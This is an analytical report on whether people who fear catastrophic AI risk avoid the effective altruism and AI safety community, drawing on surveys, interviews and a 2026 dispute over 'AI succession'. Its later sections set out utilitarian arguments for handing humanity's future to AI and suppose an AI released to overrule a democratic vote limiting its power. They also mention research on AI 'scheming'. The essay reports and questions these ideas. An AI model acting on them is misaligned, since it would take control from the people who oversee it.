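The strength of this bias in practice is hard to estimate. The question about gender received 3,245 answers in the 2022 survey and 1,916 in the 2024 survey, a fall of 41%. People may have left, grown tired of surveys or not heard about the 2024 survey. If those who stopped answering were the least satisfied, average satisfaction could stay the same while the community shrank. The results also depend on how respondents are recruited. In the extra survey in 2023–24, people who came through an email list of earlier respondents were more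 satisfied than people who found the survey elsewhere, mostly on the movement's forum.

Members who remain after ten or fifteen years are the least satisfied. This is harder to explain by survivorship, because if unhappy people leave, those who stay longest should be the happiest. Dissatisfaction therefore doesn't always make people leave. Members may become disillusioned over time, or the early joiners may always have been more critical.

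### Breakdowns by cause

The closest measure these surveys have of who cares about AI is how highly respondents prioritise it. In 2024, people who gave AI risk a higher priority were more satisfied with the community. Building the movement itself was the only other cause with a similarly strong link to satisfaction. People who gave global poverty the highest priority were less satisfied than those who gave it a middling one. How likely respondents thought they were to stay hardly varied with the priority they gave AI.

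The 2022 survey compared people's support for long-term causes, including AI, with their support for near-term ones. People who more strongly preferred the long-term causes tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more likely to expect to stay (0.29). Both correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between people. They suggest that members who prioritise AI fit in somewhat better than those who don't, which supports the complaint that the focus on AI puts off other altruists.

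This is only weak evidence against the idea that people who care about AI are especially unhappy in effective altruism, partly because a member's current priority is a poor guide to why they joined. In 2019, Rethink Charity reported that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Most of those who changed had moved away from global poverty, and most had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Many of the contented members who prioritise AI may therefore be altruists whom the community persuaded to prioritise it.

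In an extra survey for *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked respondents whether they would still have got involved if the community had largely ignored the causes they cared about most at the time. While 57% thought it at least probable, 32% thought it unlikely. Most also said that the movement's general ideas had influenced them more than its causes did. So perhaps a third of members came mainly for a particular cause, but Elsey and Moss did not say how many of them came for AI.

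In the 2022 survey, 46% of respondents agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The 37% who disagreed rejected a strong form of longtermism but were still involved in effective altruism.

Rethink Priorities could use data it already has to help test whether longtermism puts off people who are worried about AI. Its 2022 and 2024 surveys both asked about AI risk, longtermism, satisfaction and plans to stay. Among people who rate AI as a top priority, it could compare those who accept longtermism with those who reject it. If the second group were much less satisfied or less likely to stay, that would be the first numerical sign that longtermism puts them off. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the most alienated people would already have left.

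The surveys also compare respondents by diet. In 2019, vegetarians and vegans were slightly keener than meat-eaters to introduce a suitable friend to the community, but the two groups did not differ in how their own interest had changed over the year. In 2024, about a quarter of respondents were vegan and another quarter ate meat without trying to cut down.

### Experiments with other movements

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether dislike of a movement's members causes people to withhold support, but nobody seems to have done this with people who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), Nadia Bashir and four colleagues asked why people who recognise the need for social change often avoid supporting it, and suspected that the activists themselves were part of the reason.

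*Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) describes pilot studies in which Canadian students and Americans recruited online pictured typical feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. In one of the main experiments, undergraduates read about either a typical feminist, who took part in rallies, or an atypical one, who raised money through social events. They all then read the same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by the feminist they had read about. Students who read about the typical feminist saw her as more militant and eccentric, and reported weaker intentions to support women's rights.

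An experiment with 140 Americans had much the same result for environmentalists, and suggested this was because participants did not want to affiliate with the typical activist. Pacific Standard concluded bluntly that people fail to act in environmentally friendly ways because they don't want to be associated with environmentalists.

This is close to what may happen in AI safety, since the argument stayed the same and only the person making it changed. But the experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading an article, and few people decide whether to change careers that way. The reason for the effect is also less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers controlled which activist people read about, but not whether people wanted to affiliate with that activist. They inferred the role of wanting to affiliate from a mediation analysis, a statistical method that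 checks whether one measured response can account for another.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to the bundled ideals. The typical activists seemed both militant and eccentric, and only the eccentricity has much in common with veganism or an interest in the far future. Other research suggests militancy alone can do damage. In a separate series of six experiments, people were less supportive of movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, their reaction also reduced support for the movement's central cause. Polyamory doesn't inconvenience the public as such tactics do.

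According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, stereotypes vary between activist groups and can be positive. Another study found that people judged environmental activists to be less warm, but no less competent. If people see members of the AI safety community the same way, that reputation might discourage someone from socializing with them without making their technical claims less convincing.

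### A study that would settle the question

In Todd's ideal survey of drop-outs, researchers would choose a sample in advance, collect enough information to predict who might leave, and try hard to find everyone five years later. For the question of bundled ideals, the sample should be people just starting an introductory course on AI safety. Surveys of alignment researchers reach people who care about AI but miss those who gave up before entering the field.

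Before the course began, participants would say how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, why they had signed up, and what they thought of longtermism, utilitarianism and the other ideals. They would also say which of these views they expected the group to require. Later, the researchers would record separately whether each person was still in the community and whether they still worked on AI risk. An interviewer from outside the community could ask those who had left for their reasons, starting with an open question to avoid suggesting an answer.

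The researchers would then compare people who accepted the core claim but rejected an ideal with people who accepted both. They would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between drop-out rates of 40% and 30%. A single large provider such as BlueDot Impact could probably recruit enough people.

Even then, people who reject longtermism might leave more often for some other reason, such as less interest in abstract arguments generally. To test this, the course provider could randomly assign classes to one of two versions with the same material on AI, only one of which would include a session on longtermism and invitations to effective altruist events. If sceptics of longtermism left more often after that version than after the other, the added material would be the cause. A further trial could test the effects of the session and the invitations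 separately.

People who had avoided the course because of its reputation would still be missing. Researchers could reach them by surveying a whole year group of computer science students before any group started recruiting, then seeing which of those worried about AI later signed up.

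## Researchers who share the concern and avoid the community

Surveys of effective altruists can't reach people who never joined. AI researchers are a better group to study, because a professor or engineer can work on the dangers of AI in an ordinary job, without the community's forums or friendships. If many of them accept the case for catastrophic risk but still avoid the community, the ideals it bundles with that case may be part of the reason.

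### How widely researchers share the concern

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At least half of them therefore put the risk at 5% or higher, while Nanda thought 1% was enough to act on.

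*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those who found the subject interesting were probably more likely to reply.

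Many of the experts did not know the community's vocabulary. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the tendency to seek power that Bowman illustrated with his pi machine. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that better explanations would help, but people who aren't worried about AI also have little reason to read about it.

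The concern extends to people who study AI's effects on society. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through a conference that attracts both groups. The experts rated four risks, considering both likelihood and severity. They rated human extinction among the two higher risks, and technical, social and governance researchers gave similar ratings. This is some evidence against the common view that one camp worries about extinction and another about present harms, though people who attend a conference on safe AI are not typical.

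Publications give a rough idea of how many people work on safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 13,426 authors with at least one paper that touched on safety. Only about a thousand people work full-time on the risks of advanced AI, so most of these authors are probably not part of the community. But many study everyday faults, such as systems that fail on unfamiliar data, and may never have thought about extinction.

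### Suspicion in universities

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who has written about existential risk. He said that until recently, most academics dismissed alignment research and the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the academics' suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

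Krueger and Saphra were mostly describing academics who dismissed the argument for catastrophic AI risk along with the people making it. Their accounts fit the idea that the argument can sound like a sign of group membership. Their accounts are weaker evidence about academics who weighed and accepted the argument but disliked the community.

Some of the suspicion was about the quality of the research. LessWrong hosts detailed discussions of alignment alongside posts about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits. Krueger wrote on the forum that some claims common there, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", make established researchers think its users are very confident and know very little. A researcher put off by this may not object to anyone's ethics or way of life.

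LessWrong is also hard to avoid. To join the more technical Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. These practices favour people who already spend time in the community, though they don't require a belief in longtermism.

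Safety research has entered the mainstream. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" and said universities had no shortage of students for it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten major conferences and found that the share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. A doctoral student can now take up the subject in her own department and publish at the same conferences as everyone else.

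A researcher who avoids the community may still depend on it for money. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, and that Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on "navigating transformative AI", some of it at universities. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

### AE Studio's two surveys

In spring 2024, AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, ran the most detailed survey of alignment researchers' values, which about 125 of them answered. It also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. A researcher who avoided both forums was unlikely to hear about either survey, so the results describe people who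 had at least some contact with the community.

One critic suspected that the alignment sample was mostly junior people with little involvement in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most respondents were under 30 and that 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

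Men outnumbered women by about 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers, compared with about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists. AE Studio also reports that 84% of the alignment sample were men, which would be about 5 to 1 if everyone else were a woman. On either figure, a woman entering alignment research would have been in a smaller minority than in effective altruism.

Both groups valued compassion highly and tradition little, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 55% of the alignment researchers. Only two of the effective altruists and four of the alignment researchers were conservatives. The differences between the groups suggest that even alignment researchers who read LessWrong are not simply effective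 altruists who chose a technical career.

AE Studio asked the effective altruists for their own views on longtermism and what they thought the movement as a whole believed. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40% would. They also overestimated how promising other members considered work on AI risk, predicting an average rating of 4.43 on a five-point scale when the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio suggested that members were judging the movement by where its largest funders put their money.

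This misjudgement means that a newcomer who asks members what the group believes will get an exaggerated answer, and may stay away because of a demand that most members don't make. The survey doesn't show that anyone has stayed away for this reason.

The alignment researchers misjudged one another too. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also greatly overestimated how much their peers valued intelligence over qualities such as work ethic and people skills. This misconception could discourage newcomers who worry that they aren't clever enough. More than 55% wanted the field to draw on more disciplines, a larger share than they had predicted. The answers about timing are probably the most dated, because AI has advanced so much since 2024.

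### What researchers said in interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had not sought out the subject of AI risk. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only about 40% had heard of AI alignment. They were divided over whether the main arguments for the risk were sound.

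Gates asked 55 of them whether they might work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no had other priorities or skills, wanted to see the problem in current systems, or didn't think they were at the forefront of such research.

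None of these common answers mentions longtermism, effective altruism or anyone's private life. This is evidence against the idea that bundled ideals were the main obstacle for ordinary AI researchers in 2022. But Gates asked about doing the research, not joining a community, and most interviewees knew too little about alignment to have an opinion of the people in the field.

The researchers did not have to join a reading group before Gates interviewed them. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

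Gates also helped run a pilot, described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, that compared ways of introducing the risk. About 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at leading conferences, rated eight texts and talks. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, including one by Bowman. Their least favorite was a philosophical talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, and they also gave low ratings to an essay by Ajeya Cotra, though effective altruists tended to admire both.

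In their comments, the researchers criticised philosophical approaches and asked for more evidence and less speculation. The community's style may therefore put people off even when the subject is only AI. But some researchers also disliked the emphasis on existential risk, and one reader of the results pointed out that the less popular pieces were more direct about that risk. The researchers may have been reacting to the claim itself, or to the authors' names, which they could see.

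Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had similar experiences when he talked to more than 100 academics as a doctoral student. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises his advice, which was to explain the problem rather than try to convert people, and to start with papers that academics already respected. Less experienced academics were more sympathetic.

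### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known case for keeping away from the community on principle comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres. In April 2024, Gebru and Torres argued in the journal *First Monday* that a "TESCREAL bundle" of ideologies motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence. The letters stand for:

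- transhumanism
- Extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superintelligent machines will transform the world
- cosmism, a vision of humanity merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres write that these movements share people, institutions and intellectual origins. They trace the movements' outlook to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say its members use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

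The claim about shared people and institutions is well supported. Bowman's map had much the same overlaps, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were central to both the early transhumanist discussions and the early case for AI risk. The claim that discriminatory attitudes carried over is harder to establish, because it requires evidence about people working today as well as their intellectual predecessors. Alice's experience at the Atlas Fellowship is the kind of incident we would expect if the argument were right, but one incident can't show how common such attitudes are.

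None of the four parts of the core risk claim requires any of the seven ideologies. Gebru and Torres themselves urge researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing system and to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. A person who fears AGI could readily agree with that recommendation.

Longtermism may even depend on the case for AI risk, rather than the other way around. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of a leading argument for AI risk, observes that longtermists increasingly rest their case on threats of extinction, and often name AI as the largest threat this century. Longtermism would therefore lose some of its support if AI turned out to be safe, whereas how dangerous AI is doesn't depend on whether longtermism is true.

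Values affect how people rank the risk. Silva, who accepts the TESCREAL history, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton saying that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. She objects, as do Ahmed and colleagues, that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it. Of the 2,182 safety papers she found, eight mentioned race and none made it their main subject. Believing that AI may kill everyone doesn't require treating racial harm as someone else's responsibility, so a researcher could accept the risk and still refuse to join a field that treats it that way.

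Critics have replied mainly to Torres. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers the comparison with religion by noting that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and says there is nothing sinister in that. It also says Torres's main evidence of danger is the community's fondness for wild thought experiments. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, about Torres's earlier essays, objects that Torres quoted a sentence of Bostrom's on existential risk without its opening qualifier. Defenders of longtermism also accuse Torres of confusing it with a dream of technological utopia, though one of them concedes that some early longtermists overemphasized that dream.

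These replies defend the ideologies. Someone who cares only about the danger of AI doesn't need to win that dispute, and may stay out of the community to avoid it. The German organisation AlgorithmWatch takes a similar position. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), it says it takes long-term risks seriously but finds weaknesses in how longtermism and effective altruism deal with AI's social and political effects. It doesn't want AGI to be the sole focus, so its concern is broader than the core claim, and it accepts only part of the community's version of that concern.

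Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers stayed within one field, and that about 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. They tested whether this split could be due to chance, but not the simpler explanation that people who study different problems usually write with different colleagues.

### Journals, careers and companies

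Many researchers would keep some distance from the community even if longtermism had no influence on it. Academics need peer-reviewed papers to get jobs, but many safety researchers think they have no time to write them. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which he compared to three years at the frontier of AI. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish in the usual places because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

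This causes resentment among people who do publish. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignore existing work and reinvent its methods. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, warned in 2025 that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers and might read too much into its results. According to the journalist Sigal Samuel, these critics wanted more rigour because they took the risk seriously.

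Ahmed and colleagues noticed a habit of relying on trust and reputation, and Navaie proposes formal rules to address it. Researchers would have to publish their materials and the results of attempts to break their systems, so that an outsider could check a claim without knowing the people who made it.

Bo and colleagues looked more closely at practical obstacles, but only for research with human participants, such as interviews or experiments on how chatbots affect their users. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and effects on their careers at 0.93. These ratings can't explain why anyone avoids the safety community, but the 17 follow-up interviews are more relevant. One participant said the safety groups "have money and presence" at the conference, and another suspected that AI safety people were prejudiced against academic research. A doctoral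 student described disguising an interest in AI's social effects as ordinary AI research to satisfy a supervisor.

*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) describes people who feel like outsiders in mainstream AI research, so the feeling is not unique to the safety community.

The people who take the danger most seriously have the most reason to object to the community's ties to AI companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 experts what mistakes the community was making. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the most common complaints included being "too insular". It also reports that Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, brought up the AI companies, asking what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change.

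A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked the company's research for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances, he said, and expecting a refusal affected which projects people took on. Universities offer more freedom, but the average computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary and can't train a frontier model. Someone who accepts the case for catastrophic AI risk may therefore have to choose between a company she distrusts, a nonprofit funded by donors close to effective altruism, and a university with far less computing power.

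## The 2026 dispute over utilitarianism and handing the future to AI

In 2026, several people who fear an AI catastrophe argued that an idea found in the AI safety community could help cause one. The idea, called AI succession, is that AI systems may, or should, take over from humans in shaping the future. By contrast, people who dislike the community's longtermism, shared houses or forum manners mostly find them unnecessary or unpleasant.

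Most of these critics accept that AI is dangerous but object to other people's ethics, so their complaints are more relevant to the main question than those of altruists who dislike the focus on AI. But the evidence consists of essays, anonymous press sources and rough estimates, and some of the critics compete with the company they criticise.

In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) distinguished two forms of succession: replacement, in which humans die out and leave the world to AI, and handover, in which humans live on while AI makes the important decisions. Writing three weeks after moving to San Francisco, she thought replacement had few supporters but found that many people there saw handover to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

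### How a utilitarian could welcome replacement

Dan Hendrycks, who runs a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety, argued in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that total utilitarianism could lead its followers to accept human extinction. The argument needs six premises:

1. The best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, counting good experiences minus bad ones.
2. The same amount of well-being counts equally, whoever has it.
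3. AI systems can have well-being.
4. They could get far more of it than humans could from the same resources.
5. The AI systems that take over would in fact be happy.
6. Keeping humans alive, or in charge, would reduce the total.

The first two premises define the theory, so a total utilitarian has to accept them. The other four are claims about the world, and rejecting any one of them is enough to avoid the conclusion.

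Nobody has shown that an AI system can feel anything, let alone that it could feel more than a person does. If AI systems feel nothing, replacing humans with them would destroy nearly everything a utilitarian values, and if they suffer, the outcome would be even worse. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's article, one commenter added that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's well-being. A utilitarian who wants a happy AI civilisation would therefore still have to solve the alignment problem. Another commenter replied that an AI whose goal is to maximise its own well-being might do that very well and wipe out humans in the process.

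A utilitarian can also deny that humans must disappear. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", AI systems that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do, and a compromise in which these systems get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If well-being rises in proportion to resources, leaving humans that share reduces total well-being by at most 0.01%. A utilitarian with even slight doubts about the theory has good reason to accept so small a loss.

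Hendrycks replies in AI Frontiers that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. He worries about utilitarians who do not want extinction but would risk it. Suppose keeping humans in charge is certain to produce 1 unit of well-being, while handing control to AI has a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units and otherwise leaves nobody alive. Handing over control then produces 10 units on average (0.01 × 1,000), so a utilitarian who maximises the expected total would choose it despite the 99% chance that nobody survives.

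This example assumes that the choice cannot be postponed. If the future could last a billion years, a century spent finding out whether AI systems are happy and safe would take up one ten-millionth of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of success by more than about one part in ten million. Total utilitarianism can therefore support great caution. One effective altruist who wants faster AI development complained that support for slowing it down had become a "sacred" value in the movement.

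Waiting does not resolve the dispute if people decide to keep control permanently. Hendrycks imagines a democratic vote to limit AI's power forever. Some utilitarians might see this as locking in a poor future, and might release an AI that could overrule the voters. A utilitarian could still refuse to release it, because the AI might turn out badly or because overriding democratic decisions tends to do harm. But total utilitarianism gives humans no special right to remain in charge, so anyone who thinks they have one disagrees with the theory itself.

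### What "existential risk" leaves out

According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes distinguished between "x-risk" and "hx-risk". X-risk meant threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, which includes AI systems, while hx-risk meant threats to humans in particular. A future in which humans vanish and happy AI systems spread through space would be a disaster in the hx-risk sense but hardly one in the x-risk sense.

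The distinction makes little difference to most current work, since preventing a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI from killing everyone reduces both risks. It matters more for recruitment, because someone who responds to a pitch like Nanda's, about a danger to everyone alive, will assume that the community wants to keep people alive. They could reasonably feel misled if they later met a member who would count a future without people as a success.

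### Hendrycks's charge against the movement

The AI Frontiers article also claims that utilitarians have unusual influence at AI companies. Hendrycks points to personal ties between Anthropic and effective altruism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Hendrycks also says that effective altruists at other companies have preferred to hire fellow utilitarians, but he gives no figures.

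A shared house or a marriage is weak evidence of what someone believes about human extinction, and Hendrycks acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names favour it. He has better evidence in what some writers have said. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", which he thinks are more likely than humans to get moral questions right. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

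Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism an "insider threat". He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the American government could block that influence. He doesn't explain how officials would identify utilitarians, or how they would distinguish those who might release a dangerous AI from those who only donate to shrimp welfare.

In the *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* discussion, the person who shared the article called it a fair stereotype of the movement and thought effective altruists needed to answer it. One reader replied that effective altruism was "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction, and objected that Hendrycks rejected impartiality because he disliked where it led, as slave owners might have done. That objection has some force, but people test almost every moral theory against cases they feel sure about, and few judgements are firmer than that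 killing off humanity would be wrong.

Other readers attacked Hendrycks's alternative theory, Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. One commenter said a table in the Eigenism paper gave the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Adelstein had already criticised Eigenism in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, published that July. He argued that the theory divides a fixed amount of concern among copies of the same person, so if enough copies were already suffering, creating a vast number of additional suffering copies would hardly be bad. Someone could accept all these criticisms and still oppose replacing humanity.

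### Hendrycks's earlier distance from effective altruism

Hendrycks had objected to the movement long before this article. In an earlier forum exchange, he wrote that he had found the Bay Area's effective altruist community on AI risk "intellectually dissatisfying" ever since starting his doctorate at Berkeley. He complained that its members had too much ego for their skill, deferred too much, and theorised about AI instead of running experiments. He also gave moral weight to what people deserve and to special obligations, such as those between parents and children. He hoped AI safety would outgrow effective altruism, which had been "the only game in town" for a long time.

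A critic on the forum said that the movement had influenced him since his first year at university, and that he had gone through an 80,000 Hours programme and taken about $13 million in donations from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation. People who wanted to work on AI risk in those years had few other sources of funding.

Hendrycks accepts the case for catastrophic AI risk. He told Time that an international AI arms race would have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. He is a clear case of someone who shares the community's fear but rejects its ideals, though his earlier complaints were mostly about research and culture and did not mention handing the future to AI. He stayed in the field and built his own organisation. He has also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, for $1 a year and no equity.

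### Williams and the call for "humanists"

In November, the week Anthropic went public, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists were too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI decide the future, to lead opposition to the industry. He wanted "humanists" to lead it instead. But many effective altruists are humanists, if the word means anyone who wants people to survive and stay in charge.

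The charge about company ties is separate from the one about utilitarianism. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes how stock market listings by AI companies could fund causes from malaria prevention to alignment research. A person who wants to stop those companies may doubt that a movement partly funded by their shares will campaign against them. One commenter on the movement's forum expected more of the money to go to technical research than to activism. Effective altruists would have this conflict of interest even if they all opposed succession, and a utilitarian with no link to the industry wouldn't have it.

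Two months before Williams, Rao had also called for checks on the movement's power, but he was more worried about how its members reason. He used the term "EA formation" for a network spanning effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He argued that its members are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers, and that they feel a strong duty to act on the results.

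One risk with the argument for replacement is that a utilitarian might raise the probability that AI is sentient from 60% to 80% without ever asking whether adding up well-being is the right way to decide humanity's fate. But Shulman and Bostrom's compromise suggests that at least some people in this tradition hedge against their own theory being wrong. Rao thinks the movement's stated aims are mostly good, and he has friends in it.

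### The November quarrel over Anthropic

The dispute reached the news on 25 November, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described discussions inside Anthropic. People familiar with the discussions said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

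Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources to humans, perhaps by rules derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*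 (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's remark about life-critical decisions is compatible with his denial that he supports handover, because a society can let AI drive its cars and still govern itself. An economy in which AI systems allocate resources is harder to reconcile with that denial, though he presented it only as a possibility. On 5 December, Williams (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

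Neither the employees' reported view nor Amodei's remarks appeal to the happiness of AI systems. According to Mills, supporters compare handover to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the cars are safer than human drivers. That argument is about saving human lives, and someone who rejects utilitarianism could accept it. The Axios report is therefore some evidence that people at Anthropic favour handover, but weak evidence that they favour it because of utilitarianism.

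### How common these views are

There seems to be no published survey of the AI safety community's views on succession, so the available figures are personal estimates. Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher cited by AI Frontiers, guesses that roughly 10% of AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they believe AI will be morally better than people. He thinks another 5% would accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive. This second group resembles the accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence or energy use and need not care about well-being. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up about 15% of AI professionals, most of whom do not work on safety.

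Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing the future to AI, and that support is higher inside AI companies. He calls the view mainstream in effective altruism and extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo was new to San Francisco, and the people she met there may not be typical.

It is also unclear what "support" means. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that handover wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Scott Alexander is more positive. He would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told Axios that the expectation of handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles. But The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported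 that he said in a lecture that people agreed only that it was inevitable, not that it was good. A useful survey would ask separately whether people expect handover, whether they prefer it to a halt in AI development, and whether they want it.

Effective altruists do not all accept utilitarianism either. Nanda and Vanessa, for example, both worked on AI risk without accepting it. People can also care about AI welfare without wanting to hand the future to AI, just as they can oppose cruelty to pigs without wanting pigs to run the country. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), MacAskill urged the movement to work on both AI welfare and the danger of a few people gaining too much power.

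### Opponents of succession and rivals of Anthropic

Some critics had a commercial reason to speak up. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described human control as the company's "core belief". According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the investor Bill Gurley posted about "handoverism" on 16 November, days before Anthropic went public. Ball also works for OpenAI, but in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) he presented the argument as his own rather than the company's.

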